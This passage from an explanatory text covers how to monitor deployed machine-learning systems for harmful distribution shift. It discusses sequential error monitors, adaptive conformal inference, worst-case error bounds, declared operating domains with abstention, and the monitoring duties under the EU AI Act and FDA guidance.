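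The method needs no assumption about the type of shift, but it does require a loss with a fixed maximum, independent cases and correct answers for at least some live inputs. It also has to allow for uncertainty in the starting error. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 cases from before deployment left about 2.5 points of uncertainty. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm therefore sounded only when the lower limit on the live error was about 7.5 points above the measured starting error.

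Unlike a two-sample test on inputs, this monitor ignores harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed a digit classifier distorted images and looked for a 10-point rise in its error rate. Blur and added zigzag lines did not consistently trigger the alarm, but moving and slightly warping the digit did, even though this distortion would look the mildest to people. In a test with photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

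### Slow averages and late labels

When the distribution keeps drifting, the monitor's guarantee concerns the average error rate since deployment, which responds slowly to change. If a system has a 5% error rate for 300 days and then a 15% error rate, the average takes another 300 days to reach 10%. A monitor with a tolerance of 5 points shouldn't raise an alarm before that, even though the daily error rate has tripled.

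To react sooner, the company can start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of them does. With endless new tests, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the guarantee can only limit how often false alarms occur. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, false alarms are at least 1/δ days apart on average. Limiting them to an average of one per 1,000 days means the gambler in each test has to reach $1,000 instead of $20. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% then takes about 350 graded replies instead of 160.

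Automatic grades can help a monitor raise its alarm sooner. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) added prediction-powered estimates to Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor. At each time step, the new monitor received one case with a human label and 15 without. The table gives the step at which the average error passed the limit and the approximate step at which each monitor raised its alarm.

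| Task | Limit passed | Alarm, human labels only | Alarm, with automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images under increasing noise | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model answering harder questions from step 200 | 280 | 530 | 500 |

A monitor that used no human labels never raised an alarm in the image test. Automatic labels cut the delay by a useful but modest 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. Better labellers helped more, and with GPT-4.1 as the labeller in the second task, the average alarm came at step 450. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Most companies would want a lower chance, which would lengthen every delay.

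A monitor of this kind can't detect a change until the correct answers arrive. Suppose the phone company's system sorts 20,000 complaints a day by cause, and an engineer confirms the true cause ten days later. If the company checks 40 complaints a day and the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, collecting the 160 results needed for an alarm takes four days. The alarm then comes after about 14 days, when the system has sorted 280,000 complaints and made 14,000 more errors than usual. Checking more complaints a day would shorten the four days of collection, but the company would still have to wait ten days for an engineer to confirm the causes.

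Labels can also arrive at different speeds for different outcomes. A bank learns of a default when the borrower misses payments, but it can't be sure a loan is good until the last instalment. If it counts only settled cases, a new group of loans will at first seem much riskier than it is. The bank can avoid this by checking whether each borrower is up to date at a fixed point, such as 12 months into the loan, though it will then detect real problems later.

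### Adaptive conformal inference

Some systems can adjust how cautious their predictions are as errors arrive. Conformal methods turn a single prediction into a set of answers or a range of values that should contain the right one with a chosen frequency. For example, the phone company might forecast its calls for a given hour and want a range that misses the true number only 10% of the time. It looks at how far off its past forecasts were and makes the range wide enough to have contained the true number 90% of the time. This works if past and future errors are exchangeable, but drift violates that condition.

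Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that assumption by adjusting the width after every forecast. Let α be the target miss rate and α_t the level the method uses in round t, where a lower level gives a wider range. Let err_t be 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, which is the ratio the company wants.

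The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T rounds, the level has changed by γ times the sum of all the differences α − err_t. The level also can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the method includes every possible value, so it cannot miss and the level rises again. Above 1, it includes none, so it must miss and the level falls. The sum therefore stays bounded, and

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

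With a step of 0.01, a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 0.91/100, so the average miss rate is within about 0.9 percentage points of its target. The argument does not use probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent. After only 1,000 rounds, the limit is 9.1 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak for a new system.

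A larger step tightens the bound. With γ = 0.05, the bound falls to 0.19 points after 10,000 rounds, but each miss moves the level by 4.5 points, and the ranges swing between too narrow and too wide. This is similar to the trade-off in choosing how many months of scores to average.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual conformal one, because it holds only on average over the stream. A good average can include bad weeks. Suppose the company makes 100 forecasts a week. If all of them are right for nine weeks and all are wrong in the tenth, the level rises by 0.9 and then falls by 0.9, and the pattern can repeat indefinitely. The average miss rate is exactly 10%, but the company has the wrong number of staff for one week in every ten.

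The method can also meet its target with useless ranges. Twelve misses in a row push the level from 0.1 to below zero, and the next forecast then includes every possible number of calls, so it can't be wrong and counts as a success.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily prices of 12 stocks, predicting a range for the size of each day's price movement. They showed four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% coverage on all 12. But they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, about two years, so a bad week could go unnoticed. Stock predictions can also be checked every day, and few other applications get such fast and complete feedback.

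Averages over time can also hide differences between groups. If a method misses all of one kind of case, which makes up 5% of the total, and 5.3% of the others, its average miss rate is still 10%. In experiments on recognising human actions and on images, Han and colleagues found that good average coverage after a shift could hide severe failures in some categories.

### Bounds on the worst case

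A model's overall error rate limits its error rate on any large group. If the overall rate is 10%, the rate on a group that makes up at least half of the cases is at most 20%, because the group's errors can't exceed the total. In general, the limit is the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the cases.

| Group's share of cases | Highest possible error rate if the average is 10% |
|---|---|
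| 50% | 20% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% or less | 100% |

The company doesn't have to know who is in the group or have recorded what distinguishes its members. But the bound doesn't cover groups that make up a tenth of cases or less, which are often the ones an evaluator worries about.

The same arithmetic limits the effect of a future covariate shift. If no kind of case becomes more than twice as common, every importance weight is at most 2, and the error rate can't more than double. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes distributionally robust learning, the wider field, as seeking guarantees under the worst shift within a specified set. The evaluator has to choose a set large enough to include the shift that actually happens, but small enough to give a useful bound.

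Measuring error rates by category can give a tighter limit. In the earlier example of 80% coding and 20% writing requests, with error rates of 10% and 40%, the average error is 16%. If any kind of case can become up to twice as common, the average could rise to 32%. If only the balance between coding and writing changes, doubling the share of writing to 40% gives an error rate of 22%. Like any reweighting, this calculation assumes that the error rate within each category stays the same.

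These limits apply to true error rates, so the evaluator should calculate them from the top of the audit's confidence interval. If an audit finds an error rate of 10% with a margin of 3 points, the evaluator should use 13%, which gives a limit of 26% for half of the cases. The limits also don't cover concept shift, which can raise the error rate even when the mix of questions stays the same.

### Declared operating domains and abstention

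A developer can limit a system's inputs instead of guaranteeing its performance on every possible input. Engineers of self-driving cars declare an operational design domain, which lists the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that a car is built for. The car should not drive itself outside those conditions. A phone company might similarly restrict its chatbot to questions in English about bills and returns for products it currently sells.

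A declared domain is easiest to enforce when a simple rule can check it, for example by looking at the language of a message or the product number on an account. Testers can also use the declared domain to decide what their evaluation set needs to cover. The proportions of different cases within the domain can still change, so the error rate can change even when everyone follows the rules.

Many boundaries are harder to check, so developers add a detector that passes unfamiliar inputs to a person. Suppose 2% of messages are unfamiliar, and the chatbot gets 60% of these and 4% of the rest wrong, for an overall error rate of 5.1%. A detector that catches 90% of unfamiliar messages and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones lowers the error rate on the messages the chatbot answers to 4.1%. Staff must handle the 6.7% of all messages that the detector flags, and nearly three-quarters of these are familiar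 messages flagged by mistake.

The 90% detection rate is the weak point, because a developer can measure it only on kinds of unfamiliar input that somebody has collected, and the next kind may look quite different. If the detector catches only 30% of the unfamiliar messages that arrive, the error rate on answered messages is 4.8%, which removes most of the benefit.

How strange an input looks also doesn't reliably predict whether the system will fail on it. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments, moving a digit slightly did more harm than visibly blurring it. A detector that rejected the images that look strangest to people would have discarded many that the classifier classified correctly and kept many that it misclassified. Under concept shift, the inputs that cause failures look familiar, so the detector accepts them.

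Abstention also changes what the company learns. If it audits only the messages the chatbot answered, it can't tell whether the detector is sending the right ones to staff. To check, it can have staff record what the chatbot would have said for a random sample of the messages they take over. Some customers will also rephrase a refused question until the chatbot answers it, so inputs from outside the domain return in a more familiar form.

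### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for evaluation data and monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Under Article 10, the training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires.

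These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 10 does not say how to measure representativeness or how much is enough. Suppose 5% of the applicants a hiring system will assess are over 60. One provider uses a test set of 1,000 applicants that mirrors this share, so it includes 50 people over 60, and an error rate near 10% in that group has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. A second provider includes 300 people over 60, which reduces the standard error to 1.7 points but makes the raw average unrepresentative of all applicants. Both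 could argue that they comply, the first because its test set matches the makeup of the population and the second because its test set covers older applicants better.

The article also doesn't specify what period the data must come from. A provider might use data on last year's applicants for a system that will assess next year's, and the article sets no age at which data stop being representative. It refers to the persons or groups on whom the system will be used, but doesn't specify whether to count each person once or each application separately. Technical standards may settle some of these questions, but they cannot provide next year's distribution.

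Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written monitoring plan, to check that it still complies. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The article doesn't prescribe a random sample, a false-alarm rate or a maximum delay in detecting a change. A provider that relied on user complaints would collect some performance data but could not reliably estimate the system's error rate.

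In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance that lets manufacturers of medical AI submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original device. The plan describes each planned modification, the method for developing and testing it, and its likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan and keeps the device within its intended use.

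The approach suits periodic retraining, because the manufacturer commits to the tests and pass marks before it sees the results. It doesn't ensure that the test data for each update match the patients on whom the updated model will be used. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers monitoring after release, because changes in patients, equipment or clinical practice can reduce a device's performance. FDA guidance contains recommendations rather than binding rules.

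A change control plan covers the manufacturer's changes to the model but not changes in the model's environment, such as the pandemic that led the University of Michigan Hospital to switch off its sepsis alerts. To respond to changes in the environment, a hospital needs staff who watch the alerts and have the authority to stop them.
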